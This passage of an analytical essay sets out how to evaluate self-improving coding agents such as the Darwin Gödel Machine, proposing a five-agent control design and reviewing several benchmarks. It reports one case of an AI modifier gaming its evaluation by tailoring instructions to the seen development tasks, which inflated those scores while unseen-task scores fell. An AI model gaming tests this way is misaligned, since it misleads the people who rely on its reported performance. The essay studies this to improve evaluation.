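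But whole-file overwriting probably can't explain most of the failures, because the agent's own files are short. In the winning lineage, the first change lengthened the main file from 203 lines to 276, and the second lengthened the editor from 155 to 212. If the model copies one line in 10,000 wrongly, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, rewriting 276 lines introduces an error less than 3% of the time. Many of the fixed modifier's failures must have other causes, such as bugs in the new code. Retries and checks, which are also standard features, could prevent some of these.

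The share of working children is also an imperfect measure of the modifier, because the test is whether the child can edit code. A child that inherits a good editor from its parent may pass more easily, regardless of which agent made the latest change.

### The missing control

The missing control is a run in which a fixed agent with a string-replacement tool makes every modification. Researchers would create this agent by adding the tool to the starting agent and removing its overwriting command. The agents it modifies would still descend from the bare starting agent.

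If this version reached about 50%, adding one tool by hand would have matched the entire gain from self-improvement in this experiment. If it stayed near 39%, the full system's advantage would have to come from something else. Researchers would need several runs to tell these results apart, as with the existing versions.

A study could also use an established coding agent as the fixed modifier. *HarnessX* (2026) includes a similar control. Its system normally improves scaffolds with a four-stage process, and the control replaces that process with a single Claude Code session per round. Both versions have the same infrastructure and number of rounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the modifying process.

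In a related swap, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving paper acceptance and robot rewards, and ran them for 50 iterations on grading mathematical olympiad solutions. They kept the modifier fixed during those iterations in every version.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median improvement in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 10 |
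| Modifier only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

This is good evidence that the modifier itself had improved, because it produced the 62-point gain starting from the original task agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to features such as a memory of earlier results and a record of which changes helped. But people could also have written those features, or told the original modifier which answer format the test required. The comparison didn't include a hand-improved modifier, so we don't know how much of the gain was recovery.

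An agent that builds a better editor and then uses it to build other features is improving itself. The control helps predict whether progress will continue. A better editor may produce one large gain and nothing further, whereas a modifier that keeps improving could speed up later progress.

### A design with five agents

A study that wants to separate recovery from new techniques needs five agents.

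| Agent | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Bare starting agent | The score before any improvement |
| Restored starting agent | The score after people add the known missing features by hand |
| Hand-built agent | The score of an existing agent that people designed |
| Agent evolved from the bare start | What the search achieves when known features are missing |
| Agent evolved from the restored start | What the search adds when the known features are already there |

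All five should use the same model, tasks, time limits and number of attempts. If the evolved agents make three attempts at a task, the others should also get three, with a simple rule for choosing between patches. An agent can add repeated attempts to its own code during a run, so researchers should also test every agent with one attempt. The two searches should also have equal budgets.

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the restored starting agent would be able to replace strings, view part of a file, insert text and undo edits, but it would have no command for overwriting an existing file. Its prompt would include Anthropic's suggested steps, and it would have a way to shorten long conversations. Most of this already exists in public code.

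Researchers should write down the list before the run, drawing only on agents published by then. If they wrote it afterwards, they could include everything the run had found, and every gain would look like recovery. If the restored agent scores far below the hand-built agent, the list probably leaves out something important.

A restored agent that modifies itself also starts with a better editor for making the changes. The two evolved agents can therefore differ because one search had a better starting point or because it had a better modifier. An additional search, almost the same as the missing control, could separate these effects by starting from the bare agent and using the restored agent as a fixed modifier.

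### Two invented outcomes

The scores below are invented, although three of them are close to real results from the Darwin Gödel Machine and Anthropic's agent.

| Agent | Pure recovery | Real extension |
|---|---|---|
| Bare starting agent | 20% | 20% |
| Restored starting agent | 48% | 48% |
| Hand-built agent | 49% | 49% |
| Evolved from the bare start | 50% | 50% |
| Evolved from the restored start | 50% | 60% |

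In both cases, the search gains 30 points from the bare agent, and the hand-built agent recovers 97% of that gain. The results differ only when the search starts from the restored agent, where it gains 2 points under pure recovery and 12 under real extension. Under real extension, the search can go beyond known practice, but when it started from the bare agent, it used up its budget on known features.

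So a recovered share near 100% shows that one run from one starting agent did little more than catch up, but it doesn't prove that a search method can only catch up. The published data on the Darwin Gödel Machine are consistent with both columns, because nobody has reported results for the restored agent or the agent evolved from it.

If the bare start instead led to 60% and the restored start to 50%, the results would support the argument that a simple start leaves more designs open to the search.

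Researchers should measure final scores on tasks that the search hasn't used. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a search that used 200 would leave 300. If two agents get different results on a fifth of those 300, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A 12-point gain would be clear. A 2-point gain wouldn't rule out a small extension, but it would make one of more than about 7 points unlikely. These margins cover only the choice of tasks, so researchers should also repeat each search to measure the variation between runs.

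### What to report

A paper on a self-modification run should list the features its starting agent lacks and give the score of a hand-built agent that uses the same model. Zhang and colleagues do much of this by printing their agent's tools and comparing the agent with OpenHands. They don't report how much each missing feature would change the score.

Researchers can measure a feature's contribution by adding only that feature to the bare agent or by removing only that feature from the restored agent. The two methods can give different results when one feature's value depends on another, as with repeated attempts and a safe editor. Reporting both results would show such cases.

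These tests should come before the search. If the restored features barely raise the score, either they don't suit the model or the test conditions prevent the agent from benefiting from them. A feature list written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not suit a newer model such as GPT-5 mini.

The reported uncertainty should account for variation across both tasks and repeated searches. A standard error calculated from 200 tasks shows how precisely one finished agent was measured, but not how much the result might change if the search were run again. The study should therefore report the final score of every search, including the failures.

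### Benchmarks that fix the starting agent

Several benchmarks that test how well one agent can improve another already meet part of this design. An early example is *Auto-Enhance*, a 2024 workshop paper in which one agent tries to raise the scores of given "reference agents" through tasks that include fixing bugs in scaffolds. A defective starting agent is not a problem in a test like that, because the test measures skill at repairing defects.

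*AIE-Bench* (2026) separates the agent that proposes changes (the modifier) from the agent being improved, and also covers agents that improve themselves. It fixes the starting scaffold and limits what the modifier may change and how many trials it gets, so that modifiers can be compared. To tell whether a modifier restored features the starting agent lacked or went beyond them, researchers would still need scores on the same tasks for the starting agent with those features restored and for a hand-built agent.

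Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, include five optimisation tasks that each come with a working starting agent. All the modified agents in this group use the same model, and the final score comes from cases that the modifier hasn't seen. The main measure is

gap closure = (final score − starting score) / (100 − starting score).

The share of the gap closed is measured between the starting agent's score and a perfect score, so it counts gains from standard features and new techniques equally. The Darwin Gödel Machine closed 37.5% of this gap on SWE-bench, and OpenHands would have closed 38.8% from the same starting score. A reader who saw only the first number wouldn't know that the evolved agent had only roughly matched an existing one.

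AgentSWE's results also show why it matters to test agents on unseen tasks. Across 25 runs, the selected agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 points on unseen ones. Only 13 of the 25 beat their starting agent on the unseen cases. In one run, the modifier sorted tasks by keyword and gave the agent instructions for the types it had seen. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the development cases and fell by 15.1 on the unseen ones.

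Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, come closer to comparing two starting agents. One experiment improves two agents of different complexity, and they conclude that both minimal and sophisticated agents can improve meaningfully. The modifier is a separate coding agent, so a weak starting agent doesn't handicap it. In the main experiment, every modifier works on the same starting agent for each task, gets eight evaluations per run and runs three times.

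However, most of these tasks are not about coding, and the modifiers mainly changed prompts. Scale Labs reports average improvements of roughly 8–9% for the best modifiers on three tool-use benchmarks, and almost none on two that mainly require reasoning. Ursekar and colleagues also recommend testing each version of an agent several times, although they didn't do this in their own experiment.

The olympiad-grading experiment has come closest to the five-agent design, although it lacks a restored agent. ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader, scored 67%. After 200 iterations, hyperagents reached a median of 61% when they started from a bare agent that scored zero, and 64% when they started with agents from earlier runs. A search that started with ProofAutoGrader and a modifier from an earlier run reached 70%.

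In this experiment, the searches that started from weak agents didn't match the accuracy of the hand-built agent, ProofAutoGrader. The search that started from ProofAutoGrader raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This looks like a small improvement, but the full benchmark presumably includes tasks that the search had used, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give no confidence interval.

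### What the extra agents cost

At Zhang and colleagues' prices, three searches from each starting agent would cost about $132,000. Testing the six evolved agents and the other three on 300 fresh tasks would add about $16,000. The total would be nearly seven times the cost of the original run, which is a lot for an academic group.

Newer models make the design much cheaper. At the SWE-bench team's price for GPT-5 mini, about 3.6 cents a task, six searches of 8,000 tests each, plus the final tests, would cost about $1,800. The actual cost would be higher, because a stronger model would probably write the modifications and evolved agents tend to use more text per task. The restored agent would need features that suit GPT-5 mini.

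A group that can afford only one search can still test the restored starting agent. Testing it on the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks would cost about $1,170, or 5% of the cost of the run. If it scored close to 50%, a few features added by hand would account for nearly the whole gain. If it scored 35%, the run would have produced something useful that wasn't on the list of known features.
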